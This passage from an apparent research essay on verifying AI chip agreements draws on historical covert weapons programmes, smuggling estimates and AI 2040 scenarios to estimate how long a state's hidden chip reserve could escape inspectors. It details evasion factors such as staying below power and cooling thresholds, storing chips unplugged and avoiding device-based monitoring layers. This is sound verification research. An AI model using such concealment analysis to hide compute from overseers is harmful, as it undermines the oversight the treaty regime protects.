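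The Americans suspected that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme but had little concrete information. MIT News reports that Pik Botha, a senior South African politician, told them in 1981 that the country had expanding nuclear "capacities". Narang calls South Africa the only country without a powerful protector to have hidden a nuclear weapons programme until it had a bomb.

De Klerk's government dismantled the bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest the declaration was incomplete. The declaration did not mention the bombs, and the treaty does not require new members to describe weapons they no longer have. De Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, complaining that other countries kept accusing South Africa of hiding enriched uranium.

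### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American spy satellite spotted a ten-storey radar station in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site* reports that the Soviet Union had been building it for several years, and that analysts thought the planning went back at least five years. American satellites had therefore missed it for years, even though it stood near important missile bases.

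The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. This radar faced inwards, across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, but in December 1986 one of them, Vitaly Katayev, conceded in an internal note, since published by George Washington University, that it contradicted the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation in 1989 and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

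The Soviet Union could not deny that the radar existed once the satellite had photographed it, but it disputed the radar's purpose for another six years.

### Twelve cases

The table lists these three with the cases from earlier sections, ordered from shortest to longest time to exposure. Some governments may have secretly known more than these dates suggest.

| | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Years | Main source of exposure | Outcome |
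|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fordow, Iran** | 2006 | Disputed | 2009 | 3 | Foreign intelligence, then Iran's letter | Exposed before Iran installed centrifuges |
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** | By 1978 | 1983 | 1983 | 5 | Satellite | Soviet Union stopped building it |
| **Al Hakam, Iraq** | 1988 | 1991 | 1995 | 7 | Inspectors and import records | Made agents for weapons; demolished in 1996 |
| **Al-Kibar, Syria** | 2001 | By 2005 | 2008 | 7 | Photographs of the interior | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
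| **Libya's centrifuges** | 1995 | About 2000 | 2003 | 8 | Intelligence on suppliers | Libya gave them up |
| **Iraq's calutrons** | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector, inspectors | No bomb |
| **North Korea's enrichment** | 1990s or earlier | By 2001 | 2010 | Over 10 | North Korea showed visitors | Still expanding |
| **Syria's chemical munitions** | 2013 | 2014 | 2026 | 13 | A new government | Same type of bomb used in 2017 |
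| **Iran's centrifuges** | 1985 | By 2001 | 2003 | 18 | Satellites and purchase records | Continued under inspection |
| **South Africa's bombs** | 1974 | By 1981 | 1993 | 19 | Its own government | Six bombs, later dismantled |
| **Soviet biological weapons** | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 21 | Defectors | Military institutes still closed to inspectors |
| **Dimona's plutonium plant** | 1957 | 1960 | 1986 | 29 | An insider, then French officials | Bombs by 1967 |

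Half of these programmes stayed unconfirmed for about ten years or more, although outsiders typically first suspected them after about five. Some of the dates are debatable. The figure for al-Kibar is seven years, but it would be 25 if it ran until the IAEA confirmed the reactor in 2026. The figure for Dimona would be only three years if the secret was the reactor and not the plutonium plant. Making both changes would not affect the median.

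The type of weapon seems to matter more. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria all had usable biological or chemical weapons, or the means to deliver them, before anyone confirmed what they were hiding. Of the eight nuclear cases, only Israel and South Africa are known to have built bombs before such confirmation, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. North Korea's case is uncertain, because nobody outside the country knows how much weapon-grade uranium it had by 2010. Bomb material takes years to make in plants that are hard to build, which gives other governments more time to notice.

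In nine of the 12 cases, the state, or the government that replaced it, confirmed the programme by admitting to it or showing it to outsiders. But most of these states already faced strong evidence. Only South Africa, North Korea and Syria's new government came forward largely by choice.

Insiders or people in the supply chain provided important information about the Soviet programme, Iraq's calutrons, Libya and Dimona. Inspectors helped raise the first suspicions about the calutrons, Al Hakam and Syria's munitions. In all three cases, they were checking a declaration the government had made after losing a war or to avoid air strikes. Routine inspections exposed none of the 12 cases.

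### The record of nuclear verification

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, takes a more favourable view of inspection. He reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest widely used system in each had no known major failure:

- For the spread of nuclear weapons, this was IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol.
- For American and Russian arsenals, it was a set of treaties that combined satellites with on-site inspections.
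- For nuclear tests, it was a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations.

Older IAEA safeguards, without the Protocol, did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA did not notice. Baker cites a count of seven members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have tried to acquire nuclear weapons, but no state is known to have succeeded while it was a member. No state is known to have diverted a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these safeguards either, and states that wanted a bomb mostly tried to build facilities that inspectors would not visit.

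A perfect record means little if the system has rarely been tested. A system that catches half of all violations has a 50 per cent chance of a perfect record after one violation, but less than a 2 per cent chance after six. The sensor network has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, which is good evidence that it works. By contrast, Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Iran is the only state he lists as pursuing weapons under it. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites there, and other governments had pointed them to at least some of those sites.

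There is also little evidence on missiles. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile about five years after the work began. Baker tentatively considers this soon enough, because Russia had not yet gained a substantial advantage. That is reasonable for missiles, which must be tested in flight and deployed in large numbers to matter, but five years could be far too late for something its owner can use immediately.

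At the end of 2024, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 61 states had undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That was one more than Baker reports for 2021. So "no known failure" covers many countries about which inspectors have not reached a conclusion, although an open evaluation is not an accusation.

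### Can a 90 per cent target measure the chance of finding a secret plant?

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, try to estimate how many secret nuclear programmes might escape detection over ten years. They give technologies that help a state hide a programme a score, P, and technologies that help others find it another score, D. The scores start at 20 and 50. The chance of detecting a programme is then:

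Pr = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ [1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D))]

The 0.1 means that the chance of detection is at least 10 per cent, however good concealment becomes. Allison and Herzog also assume that some state starts a secret programme once every 20 years on average. In their slowest scenario for AI progress, the chance that at least one programme escapes detection within a decade is 16 per cent. In the fastest, it is 33 per cent, or 76 per cent if easier concealment tempts more states to try. Early, heavy investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario but barely reduces the 33 per cent chance in the fastest.

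They set the 0.4 in the formula to match a detection target of about 90 per cent in IAEA safeguards, which they take to imply a 10 per cent chance of missing undeclared enrichment. This does not follow, because the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which they cite, defines detection probability as the chance of detecting a diversion of a given amount of nuclear material. Inspectors use the 90 per cent setting, or a "low" setting of 20 per cent, to decide how many samples to take when they check a state's accounts. Neither figure measures how often inspectors have succeeded.

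If one of ten declared barrels is filled with water, inspectors who open nine at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, but no chance of finding an undeclared eleventh barrel in another building. In the IAEA's 2022 glossary, finding undeclared material and activities is a separate objective from detecting diversion of declared material.

At the starting scores, where detection is 30 points ahead, the formula gives more than 99.99 per cent, not 90 per cent. It falls to 90 per cent only when detection is about five points ahead. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the historical record, since programmes typically ran for years before anyone suspected them.

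Correcting the 0.4 would not change the results much, because Allison and Herzog found that the results depend little on it. They depend more on the minimum chance of detection and on how many more states would be tempted by easier concealment. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they based their assumptions about temptation on "plausibility rather than precedent", and they offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not to predict the future. The model is useful for comparing policies under stated assumptions, but its percentages are not estimates of how often concealment works.

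Another problem is that they check their assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year only against programmes that were discovered. They count four secret programmes that other countries have uncovered since 1991 and remove two that began earlier, which leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. This count leaves out undetected programmes, which the model is supposed to estimate. If outsiders had found only half of the programmes, the true rate would be twice as high.

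### Missing cases and famous ones

The table of 12 cases also cannot include programmes that are still secret, so it probably makes concealment look less successful than it has been. The recent programmes in the table are skewed towards those that were exposed quickly. A programme that began in 2020 could appear only if it was exposed within six years, while one that began in 1970 could have stayed hidden for 50 years and still appear.

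Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. States want these weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which depend on others knowing about them. Old secrets also often come out when leaders or circumstances change, as happened in South Africa. Both arguments are fairly convincing for finished nuclear arsenals, but weaker for abandoned research or for anything that is useful even when kept secret. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret because revealing them would have meant admitting that it had broken a treaty.

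The table also over-represents famous cases, because historians and journalists write more about large programmes, long deceptions and wars than about small projects stopped after a year. Baker mentions two less famous cases, Yugoslavia and South Korea, which both pursued nuclear weapons without the IAEA noticing. An intelligence agency may also have persuaded a government to give up a programme that neither side ever mentioned publicly. Leaving out such short-lived projects would make concealment look more durable than it is, while leaving out programmes that are still secret would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

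The 12 cases are not independent either, so they provide less evidence than 12 unrelated cases would. They involve only eight states, and Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought from A. Q. Khan's network. Once intelligence agencies had penetrated that network, they had a better chance of learning about all its customers.

### The chance of staying hidden

The simplest way to turn a typical time to exposure into a probability is to assume that a hidden programme faces the same risk every year. If m is the median time to exposure, the chance that the programme is still hidden after t years is:

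P(still hidden) = 2^(−t/m)

The chance that a programme is still hidden halves every m years, where m is the median time programmes stay hidden. With a median of eight years, used here only as an illustration, a programme has a 92 per cent chance of staying hidden for one year and a 65 per cent chance for five. With a median of ten years, which is closer to the table's figure, the chance of staying hidden for five years is 71 per cent.

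The risk of discovery probably changes over time. It may be high while a state is buying equipment and putting up buildings, then fall once everything is in place. It may rise again as more people learn the secret or fall out with the government. A war or revolution can also expose several secrets at once. Iraq's defeat in 1991 led inspectors to its calutrons and Al Hakam, and Assad's fall led them to the munitions and the reactor fuel.

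The table offers a weak test of whether the risk of discovery is constant over time. If it were, and the median time to discovery were ten years, one or two of the 12 programmes should have been discovered within their first two years. None were, but there is about a one in five chance of that happening by luck. Another possible explanation is that programmes caught early rarely become famous.

Even if each programme's risk of discovery never changed, the average risk would fall over time because the careless programmes would be caught first. Suppose half of all programmes are careless and stay hidden for a median of four years, and half are careful and stay hidden for a median of 16. After eight years, 25 per cent of the careless ones and 71 per cent of the careful ones would still be hidden, so careful programmes would make up about three-quarters of the survivors. A programme that has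 already stayed hidden for eight years is therefore more likely to stay hidden for another year than a new one is.

Programmes that never come to light can be added to the calculation in a similar way. If s is their share of all programmes, and the rest have a constant risk, the chance becomes:

P(still hidden) = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/m)

The table keeps the median at eight years for programmes that are eventually exposed, and adds different numbers of permanent secrets to the 12 known cases:

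| Permanent secrets added | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 92% | 65% | 42% | 18% |
| **3** | 93% | 72% | 54% | 34% |
| **12** | 96% | 82% | 71% | 59% |

Allowing for undiscovered programmes hardly changes the estimated chance of keeping a secret for one year, but it matters more over longer periods. If there were three such programmes, the median length of concealment for all programmes would rise from eight years to about 11. If there were 12, the chance of keeping a secret for 20 years would more than triple and half of all programmes would never be exposed, which further study of the known cases could not reveal.

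## How do AI chips compare with weapons as things to hide?

Under an agreement to limit AI chips, inspectors could count every chip in a country's declared data centres and still not know whether it had more elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' job into three tasks: monitoring the chips they know about, following new chips from the factory, and finding chips a state already has and is hiding. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller numbers of chips come to matter.

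Advanced chips are harder to make in secret than the weapons in earlier cases, but they are easy to store. If inspectors could follow every new chip, a state could hide only those it already had when the agreement began. A lot would then depend on the state's first declaration, as it did in Syria.

### Supply

Iraq could make calutron parts in its own workshops, but Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

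With so few suppliers, inspectors could more easily draw up a material balance. They could compare the chips states declared with the factories' shipments, and check the shipment figures against the memory and other parts the factories had used. Epoch AI, a research group, already makes similar estimates from outside. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much memory, packaging and advanced silicon the leading chip designers use.

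The balance would be less reliable for chips made in China, because inspectors would need records from the state they were checking. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the Chinese company Huawei has overtaken the American company Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem, because no international inspectorate recorded where they went. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing capacity equal to 20.2 million H100s, with each of Google's TPUv7 chips counting as about 2.3.

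If tracking began soon, untracked chips would quickly become a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold before tracking began would account for 40 per cent of all computing power sold to date after one year of tracking, and 16 per cent after two. But the number of untracked chips would stay the same, and their share would fall more slowly if the agreement limited production.

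### Civilian use

AI chips share the two features that make biotechnology hard to limit. Outsiders can't easily tell what a chip is doing, and the civilian economy uses chips widely. The chips that train AI models can also run search engines and choose advertisements.

If an agreement limited the number of chips, a chip's purpose would matter less than a weapons facility's did. Inspectors would only have to show that the chip existed and was missing from the declaration. UNSCOM, by contrast, argued with Iraq for almost four years about what the Al Hakam plant was for.

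But civilian demand also gives a state an innocent reason to have data centres, power lines and trained staff, and it spreads chips among many owners. According to Epoch AI, about a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips belongs to owners other than the very largest buyers and China. Epoch AI has no full list of these owners, but they include dozens of small cloud companies. Even an honest government might struggle to find every chip it had to declare.

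### Storage, shelf life and staff

A working site with 100 H100-equivalents, including its cooling, fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Unplugged chips need neither power nor cooling, so an ordinary warehouse could hold many more. Chips also give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. Inspectors swiped the walls of the Kalaye workshop for traces of uranium, but that method would not work for chips that a state had moved out before a visit.

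Idle chips aren't suspicious in themselves. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and buyers can take months to install what they receive.

Chips age faster than bomb material. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial. Chips also fall behind newer ones. In September 2024, the largest known AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the largest now has about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI. A state that hid 100,000 H100s in 2024 would have matched the largest known site at the time, but would now have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest. An agreement that stopped other countries from building more AI capacity would keep such a reserve valuable for longer.

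A secret AI project might also need far fewer people than Biopreparat's 30,000 or so weapons staff. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to developing the most advanced AI. A hidden project would need only some of them, and fewer still if AI systems took over much of the research. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint.

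Some of this research needs hardly any chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two prominent AI models each took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a project trying to compete with the best models would need many more chips.

Like Assad's sarin, a secret AI model could attract attention once a state used it, if the model was better than the state could have built with its declared chips. But the state could use the model privately or pretend it was less capable.

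### Power and cooling

Chips are easier to find when they are running. The electricity for a centrifuge plant making ten bombs' worth of uranium a year would run only about 300 H100s. Ten thousand would need about 10 megawatts, more than the 7.4-megawatt supply that helped give away Iraq's first calutron building. The heat has to go somewhere too, so Koopmanschap and Barten looked at the cooling equipment visible from above:

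| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, but that below that size, sites quickly become much harder to find. This conclusion relies heavily on one test of a program that looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. They acknowledge that more effort, or methods known only to intelligence agencies,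 might reveal smaller sites.

The threshold also depends on power rather than computing capacity, so a site below it can hold more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site with the same equipment would have nearly 12,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively hid it, though the larger site would be difficult to conceal. They describe the evidence on active concealment as very uncertain. A large electricity supply is weaker evidence than it was in Iraq, because many civilian data centres have one. Inspectors might have to go inside a building to learn whether it held AI chips.

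### How many chips can outsiders trace?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and located 15 per cent of them in data centres it had catalogued. Both totals are in H100-equivalents, not chips, and the 15 per cent is out of date. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

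Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue of data centres covered 26 per cent of global capacity at the end of March 2026. By September this had risen to 44 per cent, across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. So many chips were missing from the earlier count only because nobody had catalogued their sites yet. But Epoch AI finds data centres through sources such as company announcements, news reports and social media, which are much less likely to reveal a site whose owner wants to hide it.

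The 15.7 million figure matches Epoch AI's own data. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71 per cent of the total. The AI company xAI had about 0.55 million and the cloud company CoreWeave about 0.85 million, which brings the sum to about 15.7 million.

Epoch AI estimated total sales, then divided most of them among the buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and spending figures. It did not follow chips to a building, so "traced" is too strong a word. Most of its sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, a far wider margin than inspectors would want in a material balance.

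That leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million of them to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit makes more sense for a private group than for a government. Outsiders may know that a company bought a million chips without knowing where they all are, and the company's government could order it to leave some out of the declaration. Outsiders also know less about some countries than others. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for China's AI computing capacity as a minimum, partly because information is so limited.

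### Smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It extrapolated from known cases, and the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s.

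Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first adds up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, went missing or left legitimate supply chains. The total is nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably handled, then adds an allowance for buyers who got chips without going through these sellers.

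| H100-equivalents smuggled | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| **From diverted chips** | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| **From sales in China** | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| **Combined** | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. It corresponds to roughly 466,000 physical chips. This differs from the count in H100 equivalents because many of the chips were newer models than the H100.

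The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed a median detection rate of 25 per cent, based partly on estimated detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60.

At a 25 per cent detection rate, the median of 530,000 H100-equivalents implies that the detected cases involved about 130,000. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10 per cent, or about 165,000 if it were 80 per cent. As with secret weapons programmes, nobody can work out the detection rate from the detected cases alone.

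Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other case, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap is suspicious but doesn't show where the missing chips went, as was also true of the missing growth medium in Iraq.

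Another estimate, by the publication ChinaTalk, put the two-year total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Nvidia and the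 Justice Department are still investigating. Huang had little reason to acknowledge smuggling that wasn't happening, so his testimony is good evidence that chips are being smuggled, but it doesn't show how many.

### Smugglers and governments

A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors would have some advantages over smugglers. Smugglers have to buy chips abroad, get them across a border and find customers, and each step creates witnesses. A government could instead decline to declare chips its companies already own. It could also keep them on military sites and threaten anyone who might talk, as Iraq did with its biological weapons scientists.

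But smugglers have faced fairly weak opposition. Selling the chips within China is legal, and China has not promised to declare them or let American inspectors look for them. CNAS calculated that the profits from three smuggling cases were probably more than double the annual budget for enforcing American export controls. Under a treaty, inspectors might be able to visit suspicious sites, examine purchase records and interview staff. Smugglers also need to avoid detection only until the chips reach the buyer, while a government would have to keep its reserve secret for as long as it wanted to use it.

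For these reasons, the 25 per cent detection rate is a poor guide to how likely inspectors would be to find a government's hidden reserve, even if it is accurate for smuggling.

Past smuggling could still make a future declaration harder to check. China's government may not know who has all the smuggled chips, so it could leave some out by accident. It could also leave out chips deliberately and blame smugglers if inspectors found them.

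## How likely is a hidden reserve of AI chips to stay hidden?

Whether a reserve stays hidden depends on how many chips a state hides, whether it runs them, how long they must stay secret, and who is looking. A thousand unplugged chips in a warehouse could probably escape notice for a year, even if inspectors could enter any building in the country. Half a million running chips would need 400 to 500 megawatts at today's efficiency, as much as a large city district, and a state would struggle to hide them for ten years.

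The definition of "hidden" also matters, because an intelligence agency may find a site and say nothing. The estimates below count a reserve as hidden until outsiders establish that it exists, the same rule used to date the 12 historical cases.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed published analysis comes from the AI Futures Project, an American group that writes scenarios about the future of AI. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that the other side can audit. In one branch of the scenario, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. It runs them under a hydroelectric dam. The group gives this project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying undetected and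 progressing fast enough to succeed.

To reach this view, it first estimated how many chips China could divert. A reader quotes the group's analysis in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The analysis assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its policies competently. Its 80 per cent confidence range is that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the story. A reply points out that this figure does not allow for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

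The group estimates that a hidden project with 500,000 chips would have about 1/200 of the computing power of its legal competitors, because about half the world's chips would be doing AI research openly. It also estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would take about six times as long. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that a state that hid 1.5 per cent of its computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

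A smaller reserve is easier to hide but must stay hidden for longer. If the group's rule held for secret projects, a project with 50,000 chips would need about six times as long as one with 500,000. It would have the same chance of finishing undetected only if its yearly risk of discovery were about one-sixth as high.

Covert projects could shorten the wait by borrowing ideas from other developers. Plan A would make companies publish their training methods, partly so that regulators and outside researchers could check them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could then use 38 per cent of all AI progress made under the deal. It estimates that the strictest secrecy would reduce this to 7 per cent, but the public would learn almost nothing about safety.

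The same author estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to react. That is at least double the figure in the scenario, but the 20 per cent covers every way Plan A might unfold, not just the project under the dam. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

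### Are the diversion estimates too low?

Recent smuggling gives a rough check on the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the top of the range. The comparison is partly unfair, because the range covers only chips China could take without being clearly caught, and prosecutors and journalists found evidence of some of this smuggling. If the world's stock grew to 200 million, the same number of smuggled chips would be only 0.33 per cent of it. The range looks reasonable if smuggling stays at about its current size, but too low if smuggling grows as fast as legal sales.

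In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that states could declare. This is encouraging, but 1 per cent of 200 million chips is 2 million, four times the size of the covert project in the story.

Growth in the world's stock of chips also makes the accounting harder. At the end of 2025, 500,000 H100-equivalents were about 2.5 per cent of the stock. In the scenario, they are 0.25 per cent of a stock of 200 million, so inspectors would need records ten times as accurate to notice them missing. If inspectors knew the total to within 1 per cent, or 2 million, a reserve of 500,000 would have about a 93 per cent chance of escaping the material balance, according to the formula used in the National Academies' plutonium example.

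### Several ways to find the same chips

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has drafted an international agreement to do so and is optimistic about catching violators. Inspectors would audit suppliers, study satellite images and power use, visit sites and encourage whistleblowers. At chip factories, they might install cameras and count components at each stage of production, checking that the factory destroyed its defective parts.

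The team expects these methods to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. One member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. Some would be chips that a state hid before the agreement, and others might be gaming chips that someone bought in bulk and modified. The number should fall as chips wear out, but the team knows of no good estimate of how quickly they do. Chips in storage would presumably last longer than chips in use.

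Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would also keep track of AI researchers. MIRI's team guesses that progress in the most advanced AI would fall to about a third of its current speed if the top 500 researchers stopped working on it. Inspectors could keep track of 500 people much more easily than search every warehouse. But this works only while human experts are essential, and AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. The team expects verification to get harder for this reason, and wants an agreement soon.

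Baker, who wrote the review of nuclear agreements, has since worked with colleagues on a scheme for checking AI agreements. Its six layers are largely independent, so a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Some are security features inside the chips, some are monitoring devices attached to them, and some depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices do not exist yet.

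Independent layers of detection can be powerful together even if each is weak. If each of six layers has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. But a monitoring device can report only on the chip it is attached to, and an undeclared chip won't have one. If a hidden reserve avoids three of the six layers in this way, the chance of catching it falls to 66 per cent. The scheme is therefore better at catching a state that misuses its declared chips than one that hides chips.

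In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter thought a covert project would fail even with less elaborate checks if the deal also dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. The commenter put the chance that espionage would expose the project at more than 70 per cent, and added that chips mostly break after about five years of use, which would leave the project with no replacements. Another commenter replied that each country would still gain power by secretly building a better AI than the agreement allowed, so both would be tempted to try. Past cases suggest that this temptation is real. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its biological weapons programme as it signed the ban, although its leaders knew how dangerous the weapons were.

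### A worked estimate

The historical programmes stayed hidden for a median of about ten years. If the risk of discovery is the same every year, that median implies a 71 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years. But most of the 12 programmes were factories, and most of the inspectors had limited powers, so an estimate for chips has to adjust for both.

The yearly risk of discovery is first adjusted for the reserve's size and use. AI servers usually hold eight chips each, so 10,000 unplugged chips would be about 1,250 servers, which a few guards could watch in one warehouse. It seems reasonable to halve the risk for a reserve like this. Half a million chips would be more than 60,000 servers, and moving them would take many lorries and create many witnesses, so the risk stays at the historical level. Running them would also require a power supply, cooling and technicians, so the risk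 doubles. These adjustments are guesses. The closest historical match for a reserve of unplugged chips is Syria's empty munitions, which stayed hidden for 13 years, but that is only one case.

The second adjustment is for access, and here there is slightly more evidence. In four cases, inspectors gained access to a country after a war or a change of government:

| What they were looking for | Access began | Time until confirmation |
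|---|---|---|
| **Iraq's calutrons** | April 1991 | 3 months |
| **Al Hakam** | April 1991 | 4 years 3 months |
| **Syria's chemical munitions** | December 2024 | 17 months |
| **Syria's reactor fuel** | December 2024 | 19 months |

The median time to discovery in these four cases is about a year and a half, compared with about ten years across all the historical cases. This suggests that very good access multiplies the yearly risk of discovery by about six. That multiplier is probably too high for a treaty between the United States and China, since neither would have lost a war or its government. The four cases also leave out anything in Iraq or Syria that inspectors never found. A factor of two is a cautious guess for inspectors who can ask to visit undeclared sites but face some obstruction, and a factor of one, meaning no increase, fits inspectors who mostly see declared sites.

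With m as the median of ten years, t as the number of years, u as the factor for size and use, and a as the factor for access, the chance of staying hidden is:

P(still hidden) = 2^(−t × u × a ÷ m)

For five years, this gives:

| | Mostly declared sites (a = 1) | Wider access, some obstruction (a = 2) | Very good access (a = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 in storage (u = 0.5)** | 84% | 71% | 35% |
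| **500,000 in storage (u = 1)** | 71% | 50% | 13% |
| **500,000 running (u = 2)** | 50% | 25% | 2% |

Doubling the time squares the probability of staying hidden, so a reserve with a 50 per cent chance of lasting five years has a 25 per cent chance of lasting ten. The same reserve has an 87 per cent chance of lasting one year. A state that needed its chips for only a few months, perhaps to finish one important model before anyone could react, would therefore have a good chance of keeping them hidden in most of these situations.

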